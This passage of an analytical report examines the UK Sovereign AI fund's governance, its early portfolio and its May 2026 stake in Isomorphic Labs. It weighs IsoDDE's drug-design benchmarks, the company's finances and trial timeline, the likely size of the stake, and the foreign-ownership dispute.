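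The fund said Britain could succeed in health because it has an established system of drug regulation and a National Health Service with records on a whole population and links to clinical trials. These strengths are probably most useful to companies that train models on patient data or test treatments in people. A company that designs molecules depends more, at least in the early stages, on chemical and structural data and on skilled researchers, of whom Britain has many.

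The five sectors are so broad that almost any startup training a new kind of model could apply under at least one of them. The list shows founders what the fund is interested in, but the people who approve each investment decide which companies to back.

### Who makes the decisions

Besides Wise, the senior team at the launch included Joséphine Kant, the head of ventures, who had worked at Google and at Y Combinator, an American programme for startups. The managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, also came from venture capital. Narayan told Parliament she was chosen from more than sixty candidates in a five-stage competition lasting three months. The post is a civil service appointment, and he said ministers took no part in filling it.

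Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, and answer to Parliament for the results. Ashman chairs the investment committee, which can approve individual deals up to a set limit. The board of British Technology Investments Ltd, the company that buys the shares, gives the committee this authority and receives a report from it every month. The committee also reports to a separate Sovereign AI Strategy Board, which oversees the whole programme. Ashman takes no part in decisions where she has a conflict of interest.

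Kendall promised that the committee would decide whom to back "free from political interference". The arrangement gives ministers considerable distance from ordinary deals, but it depends on the limit. Narayan did not disclose that limit or explain what would make a case exceptional enough for the company's board to decide. An MP had asked what role the chair would have in approving investments, but Narayan's reply did not mention the chair.

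The fund may have made its earliest decisions under different arrangements from those Narayan described. Kendall said on 16 April that it had already made two direct investments, but its managing partner had yet to be announced. When Narayan described the committee's powers on 22 May, after a third investment, he still used the future tense.

British Technology Investments is an unusual owner for a portfolio of this size. It was set up in 2019 as a company limited by guarantee, according to *British Technology Investments Limited*, a page on the company-data service Endole. Instead of shareholders, such a company has members who promise to contribute a fixed sum if it is wound up. British Technology Investments had net assets of about £42 million in March 2024, one-twelfth of the money promised to Sovereign AI. In July 2026, DSIT (2026) still used it as an example of a small public body with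 minimal funding.

In *Sovereign AI Unit* (September 2025), Narayan told Parliament that the plan was for the unit to invest through the British Business Bank, which already had a team that bought shares directly in research-heavy companies. Investing through DSIT's own company instead gave the department more control over how the fund worked. But a new team had to build up experience the Bank already had, though Wise said at the launch that the two were working closely together.

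### The first companies

The fund's first equity investment was in Callosum, a London company founded by Cambridge PhDs Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg. It makes software that lets different types of chip work together as one system. The government announced the second investment, in Ineffable Intelligence, on 27 April. Its founder, David Silver, previously led research at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system improves by trial and error. He also worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go.

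The British Business Bank invested in Ineffable at the same time as the fund, so both public bodies became shareholders. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* does not state how much either invested.

Six other companies received computing time after an open competition:

| Company | What it is developing |
|---|---|
| Prima Mente | Models of biological data for research on brain diseases |
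| Cosine | Coding tools for defence and other regulated industries |
| Cursive | AI agents that keep learning as people use them |
| Doubleword | Software that lets organisations run AI models on their own systems |
| Twig Bio | A model for designing the organisms used in biomanufacturing |
| Odyssey | Models that learn how the world works from sights, sounds and words |

Former DeepMind employees founded both Cursive and Ineffable. With Isomorphic, which joined in May, at least three of the first nine companies in the portfolio had founders from DeepMind. This supports the argument that Britain kept much of the benefit of DeepMind after Google bought it. It also suggests that the fund was looking for founders private investors would already know.

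The fund says its computing awards are "not a grant programme", and it asked most recipients for something in return. Kendall said the fund had signed five agreements giving it a right of first refusal when companies next raised money. Such a right normally lets the holder take up an investment before the company offers it to others, or match another investor's proposed terms. The government says this ensures that "the public captures value" from the supercomputers.

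The right is worth less than that suggests, because it gives the fund a place in the next round but not necessarily a lower price. Suppose a startup is worth £20 million and uses free computing time to train a model that doubles its value to £40 million. Before the award, £5 million would have bought 20% of the company (£5 million ÷ £25 million). Afterwards, it would buy only 11% (£5 million ÷ £45 million). The public has paid for the computing and must then pay more for the shares because the computing raised their value. A right to buy at the earlier valuation would solve this, but the launch announcements do not mention one.

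A guaranteed place could still be valuable when a successful company has more willing investors than it needs. The fund can also see how a company uses its computing time before deciding whether to buy shares. If the company does badly, the fund loses only the computing time.

### Whether £500 million is enough

Sovereign AI's *Frequently asked questions* addresses whether £500 million is enough when others are investing tens of billions. The fund answers most fully in *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), which argues that Britain should concentrate its money where it already has strengths and where government support could decide whether a company becomes a world leader, rather than try to outspend larger economies. The fund also expects its investments to attract private capital.

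Wise told Anglofuturism that two groups of critics were both partly right, those who think the state should stay out of venture capital altogether and those who think £500 million is far too little to matter. He was more concerned that Britain lacked institutions able to finance companies once they became large. His example was Anthropic, the American AI company, which had raised $65 billion in a single round. Sovereign AI's entire original budget would have covered about 1% of that.

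The law firm Travers Smith also considers the fund modest and compares it with the European Union's €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund. A large growth fund like that can support companies through their later funding rounds, where Britain's shortage of capital is worst. Sovereign AI was planned mainly for the stage before that, and Wise said it would introduce founders to bigger investors, including the British Business Bank, when they needed larger sums.

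The fund cites a programme run by Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, as evidence that public money can attract private investors. According to Sovereign AI, companies in that programme received £100 million in grants and went on to raise more than £1.25 billion privately. The figures are encouraging but do not show how much of the private investment the grants caused, because promising companies would have raised some of it anyway.

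The fund's case for investing is strongest for very young companies, where £5–10 million could pay for most of a typical Series A round and might determine whether the company hires a research team or closes. The fund says it usually invests early because its support can then have an "outsized impact". That reasoning does not apply to Isomorphic, which had billions of dollars from other investors.

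## What Isomorphic Labs had built by May 2026

Isomorphic's main asset is a set of AI models for the early part of drug discovery. Their value depends on their accuracy and on how much of the difficulty of making a medicine lies in that early part.

### How researchers find a new medicine

Most medicines work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Aspirin, for example, blocks an enzyme that helps cause pain and inflammation. Researchers looking for a new medicine usually start by choosing a target, a protein they think they can act on to help patients. They may be wrong about the target even if every later step goes well.

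They then need a molecule that binds to it. *Ruby* (Genesis Research Team, 2026), a technical report from an American competitor of Isomorphic, divides this work into three stages. In hit identification, chemists search tens of thousands to millions of compounds, or virtual collections of up to 100 billion, for a few that bind. In the hit-to-lead stage, they make tens or hundreds of variations on those few. In lead optimisation, they try to improve many properties at once. The molecule has to bind strongly to its target but not to other proteins, get into cells and stay in the body long enough to work. Improving one property often makes another worse, so chemists go through many rounds of designing, making and testing.

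The best candidates go on to tests in cells and animals, then in people. Phase I trials mainly test safety and dosage, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase II trials provide early evidence of whether the drug works in patients, and phase III trials test it in hundreds or thousands of them.

Chemists discard most molecules in the laboratory, where failure is relatively cheap. But about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, and the largest share fail in phase II. Many of these drugs bind to their target as intended but fail because they do not help patients enough. A perfect model of binding would not prevent those failures, but it could save years of laboratory work and help chemists avoid molecules that cause side effects by binding to the wrong proteins.

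### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines which molecules can bind to it. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, and for many proteins its predictions are nearly as accurate as experiments. Hassabis and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. More than 3 million researchers have used the free database of AlphaFold's predictions, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026).

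A drug designer also needs to know how the protein fits together with other molecules. In May 2024, Isomorphic and Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which predicts the joint structure of proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules, a class that includes the active ingredients of most pills. Researchers call this kind of prediction co-folding.

*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes the two steps that AlphaFold 3 and similar models share. First, a large neural network takes in the protein's sequence, related sequences from other organisms and the make-up of the other molecules, and produces a table that encodes how each pair of components relates in space. A smaller network then generates positions for all the atoms, starting from random noise and using the table as a guide. Different random starts can give different structures, so users generally produce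 several and keep the one with the highest confidence score.

AlphaFold 3 learned from structures that scientists had worked out by experiment, and it is less accurate on proteins and molecules unlike those. This is a serious limitation for drug companies, which often want to work on targets that nobody has managed to drug.

Even a correct structure does not reveal how strongly a molecule binds. Chemists often measure this with the dissociation constant, K_d, the concentration at which the drug occupies half of its target. A lower K_d means tighter binding. In the simplest case:

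**share of target occupied = concentration ÷ (concentration + K_d)**

Two molecules could look almost the same in pictures of a protein's pocket but bind there with very different strengths. Suppose each reaches a concentration of 100 nanomolar around the protein. A molecule with a K_d of 1,000 nanomolar would occupy 9% of the target (100 ÷ 1,100), which is probably too little to have much effect. One with a K_d of 1 nanomolar would occupy 99% (100 ÷ 101).

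### What IsoDDE adds

Isomorphic announced IsoDDE on 10 February 2026 in a technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. The company tested it on four tasks: placing small molecules in unfamiliar proteins, predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, estimating how tightly molecules bind, and finding where on a protein a drug could bind. The scores below come from a trade-press summary, *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

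| Test | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs N' Poses, least familiar group | Small molecules placed correctly | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| FoldBench, small molecules | Correct predictions | 76.0% | AlphaFold 3: 64.9% |
| FoldBench, antibodies | Correct predictions | 75.6% | AlphaFold 3: 47.9% |
| 334 new antibody complexes | High-accuracy predictions | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
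| FEP+ 4 | Correlation with measured binding | 0.85 | Physics simulation: 0.78 |
| OpenFE | Correlation with measured binding | 0.73 | Physics simulation: 0.72 |
| CASP16 | Correlation with measured binding | 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |
| Binding sites, all | Precision and recall (maximum 1) | 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Binding sites, hidden | Precision and recall (maximum 1) | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

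Runs N' Poses groups its test cases by how closely they resemble structures in the training data. In the least familiar group, where AlphaFold 3 was weakest, IsoDDE did about twice as well but still misplaced half of the molecules. Its lead was smaller on more familiar structures, as MoveTheNeedle.news noted. IsoDDE also predicted some cases in which the protein changes shape to fit the molecule or the pocket opens only when a molecule binds.

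Antibodies are immune system proteins that attach to specific targets, and companies engineer them as medicines. In the test of 334 complexes, a prediction was highly accurate if it scored above 0.8 on DockQ, a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a predicted contact surface matches the real one. IsoDDE reached this level in 39% of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 17%. The gap was smaller for the antibody's most variable loop, which IsoDDE got approximately right in 70% of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 58%, so IsoDDE's main advantage was probably in positioning the whole antibody on its target. When the company ran IsoDDE from 1,000 random starts for each complex, its share of highly accurate predictions rose to 59%.

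The traditional standard for predicting binding strength is a physics simulation called free energy perturbation (FEP). It gradually turns one molecule into another, both in the protein and outside it, and calculates the difference in how tightly they bind. A prediction can take many hours on a GPU and needs a good structure of the protein. IsoDDE is much faster and does not need an experimental structure.

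IsoDDE's lead over the simulations is less certain than its speed. *STORM* (Pandit, Koodli and colleagues, 2026) lists 873 measurements on 39 proteins in OpenFE, but only 87 on four proteins of the same family in FEP+ 4 and 140 on two proteins in CASP16. It puts the standard error of its own model's correlation at about 0.02 on OpenFE and 0.05 on FEP+ 4. If IsoDDE's scores are similarly uncertain, its lead of 0.01 on OpenFE means little and its lead of 0.07 on FEP+ 4 is suggestive at best. Matching the simulations with a fraction of the computation would still be very useful because chemists could check far more molecules before making any. But a correlation of 0.73 accounts for only about half of the variation in measured binding (0.73² = 0.53), so they would still have to make and test the promising ones.

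The last task was to find binding sites from the protein's sequence alone. The score measures how well a model finds real sites without predicting many false ones. IsoDDE clearly beat P2Rank, a widely used free program, but neither did well on hidden sites. The company's main example is cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. Experiments had recently revealed a second, hidden binding site on cereblon, and IsoDDE predicted both that site and the known one. The score of 0.17 suggests that this success was not typical.

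### What outsiders cannot check

DeepMind described its AlphaFold models in journal articles and made them available to other researchers, but Isomorphic has kept IsoDDE to itself. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who is developing open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*, but added that "we know nothing of the details".

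The most important missing detail is the training data. The company gave a cut-off date for the data but did not disclose their contents, so Pandit and colleagues concluded that nobody can meaningfully compare its binding scores with those of other methods. A higher score may reflect better data rather than a better model.

Their own model, STORM, uses no information about three-dimensional structure. It estimates how tightly a molecule binds from past measurements of similar molecules and proteins. It trains in less than half an hour on a single GPU, yet it did about as well as Boltz-2, a leading open co-folding model, on all three binding tests in the table. A model can therefore score well on these tests by drawing on similarities to known drugs, without learning much about the physics of binding. Isomorphic's report contains some evidence that IsoDDE's results do not depend on such similarities,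 since its accuracy was much the same for molecules that resembled known ones and for those that did not. Outsiders cannot repeat that analysis, because the company has not released IsoDDE's predictions for individual molecules.

Scientists also disagree about how much private data contributed. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to gain access to drug companies' unpublished structures before the report. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that such data were essential, because his team was still making large gains with public data. This matters for the company's prospects because competitors can probably copy a clever method sooner than they can obtain private data. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said that the company had other versions of IsoDDE, trained on different data, for work with its partners, so the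 published scores may understate or overstate what it can do in practice.

Models can also score better on public tests than on real drug projects. The Genesis Research Team tried Boltz-2 on eight sets of laboratory tests from Genesis's current drug projects with the pharmaceutical company Incyte. Boltz-2's predictions had an average correlation of 0.45 with the measured results, lower than on any of the three public binding tests. IsoDDE may also be less accurate on real projects, but only Isomorphic and its partners have the data to check.

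### How other models compare

In July 2026 the OpenDDE Project released a free model and said in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) that it matched IsoDDE's accuracy in co-folding. The evidence was mostly about antibodies, and even there the developers acknowledged a remaining gap. They reported a 70.0% success rate on FoldBench's antibody cases, but Jang and colleagues measured 59.4% when they ran the same model. Isomorphic reported 75.6% for IsoDDE.

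The gap was wider for small molecules. Jang and his co-authors found that OpenDDE placed 55.3% of FoldBench's small molecules correctly, fewer than AlphaFold 3. They then combined the internal tables of four models, including AlphaFold 3 and OpenDDE, and raised the best result to 67.7%, still short of the 76.0% that Isomorphic reported. On the least familiar cases in Runs N' Poses, AlphaFold 3 scored 28.9%, while two newer open models, ESMFold2 and Protenix, scored 27.8% and 21.1%. AlphaFold 3's score was more than five points higher than in Isomorphic's own report, so small differences between laboratories' results mean little. IsoDDE's lead of about 20 points is harder to attribute to such differences. If the company's figures are right, IsoDDE's clearest advantage in September 2026 was still on unfamiliar proteins.

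Competitors caught up faster on predicting binding strength. In November 2026 Genesis reported correlations of 0.74 on OpenFE, 0.77 on CASP16 and 0.86 on FEP+ 4 for its model Ruby, each 0.01 or 0.02 higher than IsoDDE's. Genesis has released much of Ruby's training data, but the model is private, like Isomorphic's. Nesso-1, an open model, reached 0.81 on FEP+ 4 but only 0.65 on CASP16.

The Genesis team also used a newer test of 494 compounds from OpenBind, the data project that the Sovereign AI Unit helped to fund. Ruby's correlation on this test was 0.57, the highest of the models the team compared, and Nesso-1's was 0.51. The British government has paid for public data that can help Isomorphic's competitors, and has also bought shares in a company that gains from staying ahead of them. Both could be good policy, but the public data reduce the value of a private lead. Isomorphic's long-term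 advantage may depend more on the medicines and laboratory data it produces than on its models.

### The company and its partners

Isomorphic registered as a British company on 24 February 2021. Colin Murdoch, its former president, said in an interview that it was separated from DeepMind because drug design needs chemists, biologists and pharmacologists, and DeepMind had no career path for them (summarised in Pratty, 2026, *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn*). By May 2026 the company had its headquarters in London and offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Lausanne in Switzerland.

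The latest accounts available when the government invested were for 2024. These figures come from Sifted for 2022 and 2023, and from Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited* for 2024:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 43 | 71 | 125 |
| Research and development | £12 million | £49 million | – |
| Loss after tax | £17 million | £60 million | – |
| Net assets | – | £12 million | £123 million |

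The company reported no turnover in 2023 and depended on Alphabet for funding. BioPharma Dive reported that the company raised £182 million in August 2024 by issuing shares to Alphabet. This share issue probably accounts for most of the rise in net assets that year.

Isomorphic first raised money from outside Alphabet in 2025, before the British government became a shareholder. The American venture firm Thrive Capital led the $600 million round, and Alphabet and its venture arm GV also invested. The company registered new shares on 31 March. At the exchange rate used earlier for the Series B, the round was worth about £440 million, more than seven times the company's loss in 2023.

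Isomorphic also had three large pharmaceutical partners. In January 2024 it announced agreements to find small-molecule drugs for Eli Lilly and Novartis. Lilly paid $45 million upfront and Novartis paid $37.5 million, together less than 3% of the $2.9 billion that Sifted gave as the potential value of the two deals. The rest depends on milestones, such as starting a trial or winning approval, so Isomorphic will receive little of it if the drugs fail.

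Novartis expanded its agreement in February 2025, about a year after signing it. This is modest evidence that the work was useful, because Novartis had seen results that outsiders had not. Johnson & Johnson signed an agreement in January 2026 that covers several targets and types of medicine. MoveTheNeedle.news gives no payment figures for either later deal.

Isomorphic also designs its own medicines, mainly for cancer and immune diseases. In July 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that the company aimed to take them through early trials and then license them to other companies. Those companies would normally pay for the large, expensive trials that follow, in return for part of the profit. If they are foreign, much of the later work could take place outside Britain, even if Isomorphic stays in London.

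### The first human trial

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Hassabis said he hoped to have "some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year", as Gulf News' *DeepMind expects clinical trials for AI-designed drugs this year* reported. No trial had begun by the end of that year. In Davos a year later, he said he expected the first trials by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). In April 2026, Jaderberg told an audience in London that the company was preparing for human studies, but Mugglehead reported that he gave no firm date.

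When Isomorphic announced its Series B in May, Hassabis explained the missed deadline differently. According to Quartz (2026), he told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant pre-clinical trials, which the company had since begun. Pre-clinical work is done in laboratories and on animals, so by this account the company may have met its original target. But Hassabis did not name the drug or the disease, so outsiders could not check its progress.

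In the same announcement, Hassabis said the company had shown its approach to be "fundamentally sound", and Jaderberg said IsoDDE had identified viable candidates with unprecedented speed. The company published no data on them with the announcement. No drug it had designed had entered human trials when the British government bought its shares. Even if the first trial began by the end of 2026, it would mainly test safety, and good evidence that the drug helped patients would probably take several more years.

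## The Series B investment, May 2026

Isomorphic had not disclosed any drug candidates when it raised its Series B. Analysts told the trade publication BioSpace that only one biotechnology company, Altos Labs, had ever raised more in one round, when it started with $3 billion in 2022. Ben Zercher of the data company PitchBook said investors had spent the previous two years pushing AI drug developers to show progress with particular medicines rather than promise a general technology. He thought Isomorphic had escaped this pressure because it had Alphabet's backing and a "DeepMind halo".

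Isomorphic Labs named seven investors but did not say how much each contributed:

| Investor | What it is | Already a shareholder? |
|---|---|---|
| Thrive Capital (lead) | American venture firm | Yes |
| Alphabet | Parent of Google and DeepMind | Yes |
| GV | Alphabet's venture arm | Yes |
| CapitalG | Alphabet's fund for more mature companies | No |
| MGX | Technology investor backed by Abu Dhabi | No |
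| Temasek | Investment company owned by Singapore | No |
| Sovereign AI | British government venture fund | No |

Three of the seven belong to Alphabet, which supplied a large part of the money, according to *估值至少达400亿美元！Alphabet旗下AI 药物研发公司Isomorphic Labs正就融资进行谈判*, 董's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Hassabis declined to disclose Alphabet's share of the company or the valuation.

A public fund that invests on market terms relies partly on the other investors to have negotiated a sensible price. Thrive and Alphabet had less to gain than a new investor from bargaining the price down, because they already owned shares, which a lower price would dilute more. But MGX and Temasek accepted the price as new shareholders. Quartz reported that Hassabis told Bloomberg the company had gone back to Thrive because it "didn't want to spend months road-showing". That may have helped the buyers,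 since a wider search for investors tends to push the price up.

The company said it would spend the money on developing IsoDDE, moving its own medicines towards human trials and recruiting AI researchers, engineers, drug designers and clinical staff. It did not say how it would divide the spending between London and its American and Swiss offices. It said the money would support its "existing hiring targets", so the company did not promise more jobs than it had already planned.

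The round raised about £1.6 billion, according to UKTN's *Isomorphic Labs raises £1.6bn to scale AI drug design engine* (2026). European Biotechnology's *Isomorphic megadeal lifts UK biotech funding to five-year high* (2026) reports, citing the trade association, that British biotechnology companies raised £2.05 billion of venture capital between April and June. If that total includes the whole Isomorphic round, all other companies together raised only about £450 million.

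### What the government announced

The UK government announced its part in the round on the same day as the company. Isomorphic was the third company the fund had bought shares in and the ninth it had supported in any way.

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said Isomorphic's work could completely change how researchers discover medicines, save years of development and give hope to people with devastating diseases. She placed it in a British tradition that runs from penicillin to MRI scanners. Sovereign AI's version of her statement also includes a line about the government "making sure those breakthroughs are developed here", which the department's version omits. Neither announcement explains how the government would do this as a small shareholder.

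Joséphine Kant, the fund's head of ventures, called Isomorphic "one of the most consequential companies being built anywhere in the world today". She said Hassabis, Jaderberg and their team deserved a country willing to match their ambition.

These reasons to think Isomorphic is important do not explain why it needed the British government as a shareholder. Kendall came closer to explaining this two weeks earlier, in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. Computer Weekly's *Sovereign AI fund supports Hassabis startup, Isomorphic* reports her argument that the countries which harness AI will lead the race to cure diseases and create trillion-dollar companies, and will also have much more powerful armed forces. On that view, a government might want a stake in any leading AI company on its territory, even one that isn't short of money, but the stake would have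 to be large enough to matter.

DSIT withheld the size of the investment as commercially sensitive. It gave the usual range as £1–10 million but added that "every company's circumstances will be different", so the fund may have invested more. The department also did not disclose the share price, the percentage holding or any conditions attached to the money.

### How large the stake could be

The figures below illustrate how much of the $2.1 billion round the fund could have contributed, but they are not estimates of what it paid. At $1.33 to the pound, an investment of £10 million ($13.3 million) would be about 0.6% of the round. An investment of £1 million would be 0.06%, and £20 million, the highest figure that appeared on the fund's website, would be 1.3%.

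The fund's share of Isomorphic must be smaller than its share of the round, because the company's valuation also includes the older shares. The £10 million therefore bought less than 0.6% of the company, whatever the valuation.

A more precise figure requires a valuation, and Reuters' *Google-Spinoff Isomorphic Raises $2.1 Billion to Scale AI-driven Drug Discovery* (2026) confirms that the company did not disclose one. The Private Ledger's *The Breakdown*, a newsletter article written soon after the round, cites two outside estimates, one of $10–12 billion and the other of $15–20 billion. Neither comes from the company or its investors, so they are little better than informed guesses. If they are post-money valuations, the fund would own these shares of the company:

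| Amount invested | Valuation of $10 billion | Valuation of $15 billion | Valuation of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 0.013% | 0.009% | 0.007% |
| £10 million | 0.13% | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| £20 million | 0.27% | 0.18% | 0.13% |

Together, the seven investors would have bought between 10.5% and 21% of the company. Later reports don't establish the May valuation. In November, *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of talks at a valuation of about $50 billion, but that figure was proposed for the next round.

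The table also helps show how much the taxpayer could gain. Suppose the fund invested £10 million at a valuation of $15 billion, and Isomorphic later reached $150 billion. Before any dilution, the stake would be worth £100 million, an excellent return but only a fifth of the fund's £500 million budget. To return the whole budget from this stake alone, Isomorphic would have to be worth $750 billion, three times the value that The Private Ledger gives for the Swiss drug company Novartis. Otherwise, the fund would need several other successes or a much larger stake than its usual range allows.

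### Whether the deal fits the fund's mandate

The Stack pointed out that the fund was meant for "pre-seed to growth" startups, yet it had joined a $2.1 billion round in a company The Stack described as Google-owned. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) included Isomorphic among the "first early-stage British AI companies" to receive investment, although the company was five years old and had already raised $600 million in its previous round.

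The government had encouraged this confusion. In its announcement, it described the fund as a bet on "promising early-stage AI companies", but it stated in the notes at the end that the fund would also invest in growth-stage companies. Isomorphic is a growth-stage company, and drug design was one of the fund's published priorities, so the investment fell within the fund's remit. Whether the company counts as British is a separate dispute.

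It is harder to show that the deal served the purposes ministers had set, such as helping companies grow and attracting private money. Isomorphic already had access to far more money than the fund could offer. In 2021, three years before its large share issue of 2024, it issued £89 million of new shares while Alphabet was its only backer, according to BeBeez. Four days before the government's announcement, Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs to Raise $2 Billion in Funding* (2026) reported that the company was in advanced talks to raise more than $2 billion, with Thrive leading and Alphabet taking part. The British fund may already have been in those talks, but the round is very unlikely to have depended on its money.

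The fund could have used the same money to lead a Series A round for a much younger company. An extra £10 million would have added only about 2% to the total that British biotechnology companies other than Isomorphic appear to have raised that quarter, but it might have paid for two years of research at a single small company.

However, a fund that backed only companies other investors had neglected would probably hold many weak ones. Sovereign AI also has to earn a return, and a few holdings in well-financed companies could help pay for riskier investments. The best financial argument for the Isomorphic deal is that it gives the public a direct share in the company. The Private Ledger notes that ordinary investors can otherwise get a stake only by buying shares in Alphabet, and guesses that Isomorphic accounts for about 0.1% of Alphabet's value. But the government's stake is very small.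 An investment of £10 million comes to about 15p for each person in Britain, so even a tenfold gain would be worth only £1.50 each.

The investment may also have helped the fund. Sovereign AI was less than a month old, and Isomorphic was a famous company that had chosen not to search widely for investors. Getting a place in the round could make other founders take the fund more seriously and lead to invitations to later deals. The fund was at least able to invest in Isomorphic again in November. This benefit is real but hard to measure, and any fund could justify buying a small stake in any famous company the same way.

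### What the state could offer besides money

The fund's supporters have a better argument if the government can give Isomorphic something Alphabet cannot. Sovereign AI promised the company computing time, help with visas and other "unique levers" of the state, but it did not specify those levers or announce an allocation of computing time.

Isomorphic wanted more computing power. In *Demis Hassabis on his rush to ‘solve all disease’*, Garfinkle (2026) asked Hassabis what the new money could speed up, and he replied that "near-term, the obvious thing is more compute". He added that Isomorphic needed less of it than a laboratory trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. More computing power would let the company run more experiments and make more predictions with the models it already had.

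The state could supply only a little of this. The fund's maximum award is 1 million GPU hours, which it values at about £4.7 million. That is 0.3% of the Series B. If Isomorphic spent a tenth of the round on computing at the same price per hour, it could buy about 34 million hours, and the maximum award would add 3% to that.

Alphabet also designs its own AI chips and runs one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026) reported that by November Hassabis was saying Isomorphic had "very secure compute pipelines", at a time when turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia was worrying some other AI companies. Public computing time would be more useful to a startup without such a parent. The public network was already oversubscribed, so any hours Isomorphic used would have been unavailable to users with fewer alternatives.

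Even if visa fees came to £15,000 a person, the ten free visas would save Isomorphic only about 0.01% of what it had just raised. The faster visa decisions could be worth more, because the company recruits people with rare combinations of skills, who may take jobs in the United States if they face a long wait for a British visa.

Procurement is a poor fit for Isomorphic. Global Government Forum reports that the government planned contracts worth up to £5 million each and expected to keep the right to use what companies developed under them. Isomorphic has kept even the basic design of IsoDDE secret, so it would probably think carefully before accepting that condition for a relatively small contract.

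Health data could help with choosing drug targets, a problem that money and computing power do not solve. Medical records linked to genetic data can help researchers find the proteins that matter most in a disease. In November, Isomorphic Labs said it was building a network of partners to improve its understanding of how diseases work, which suggests it would welcome this kind of data.

Even so, it is not clear that the company gained anything here by selling shares to the government. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on half a million volunteers, already accepts applications from companies around the world. The National Health Service would face strong objections if it gave a company better access to patients' records because the state was a shareholder. The fund can help with an application, but the bodies that hold the data should apply the same rules to everyone.

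Clinical trials raise the same fairness problem, though the potential benefit is larger. If Isomorphic spent the Series B evenly over five years, it would spend about £26 million a month. A delay to one trial would hold up only part of the company's work, but avoiding several weeks of delay could still be worth as much to it as a typical investment from the fund. The government could reduce such delays without owning shares in any company, by making trials quicker to approve and easier to set up for all of them.

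The fund's best opportunity may be to influence where Isomorphic builds automated laboratories, which the company had not yet decided. Hassabis told Garfinkle he had "no doubt" that the company would eventually build them, but he wanted to get the timing right and thought the technology needed more research. Such a laboratory could bring skilled jobs and suppliers to its area, and the British government could help with the site, planning permission and recruitment. Sovereign AI was already offering grants for automated laboratories that several companies could use. A 0.1% shareholding would give the fund no power over Isomorphic's decision, but regular contact with the company might help officials make an offer early enough to influence it.

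### The other state investors

Two other governments had stakes in the round through MGX and Temasek. Bloomberg said the new support came from sovereign wealth funds. The term usually means funds that invest a country's accumulated savings, such as oil revenue or budget surpluses. It fits Temasek and MGX better than Sovereign AI, which invests for a government that borrows heavily every year.

Temasek valued its portfolio at S$434 billion in March 2025, about £250 billion, or 500 times Sovereign AI's entire budget. A £400 million investment in Isomorphic would have been less than 0.2% of Temasek's portfolio but four-fifths of the British fund's budget.

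Maceda describes MGX as a state-backed investment firm that focuses on technology. Abu Dhabi set it up in 2024 to invest in AI, computer chips and data centres, with the state investor Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. MGX does not publish a full account of its holdings, but press reports around its launch suggested it might eventually manage more than $100 billion, about 150 times the size of Sovereign AI.

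Their aims differ as well. Temasek invests mainly for long-term returns, and the Singaporean government can spend part of the returns it expects from the country's reserves. MGX also seeks returns, and its investments connect Abu Dhabi with leading AI companies while the emirate builds its own AI industry. Both can profit from Isomorphic whether the company stays in London, moves to the United States or is sold to a foreign buyer at a good price. Sovereign AI could also profit from a move or a foreign sale, but either could mean that its policy had failed.

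Singapore deals with this conflict partly by using separate institutions. Temasek concentrates on returns. The Economic Development Board, one of the models for Britain's AI plan, works to attract companies and develop industries in Singapore, and has had its own investment arm for that purpose. Britain gave both jobs to one much smaller fund. In the Isomorphic round, that fund wanted more from the company than the other investors did, although it probably had the least money to offer.

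## The dispute over foreign ownership, May to October 2026

When Sovereign AI bought shares in Isomorphic, Kendall called the company "a brilliant UK firm", according to Sovereign AI. On the same day, Bloomberg described it as belonging to Alphabet. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Isomorphic is a British company with its headquarters in London, but an American company controls it. Over the next few months, critics of the fund asked what was sovereign about public support for British companies under foreign control.

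### Who owns and controls Isomorphic

British companies must identify anyone who has significant control over them, which usually means holding more than 25% of the shares or votes, or having the right to appoint most of the directors. In December 2025, Endole listed Alphabet as Isomorphic's only controller. It also listed only one shareholder, but that was probably out of date. Companies report shareholder changes once a year, and Isomorphic had last done so in February 2025, a month before Thrive Capital led Isomorphic's first outside funding round.

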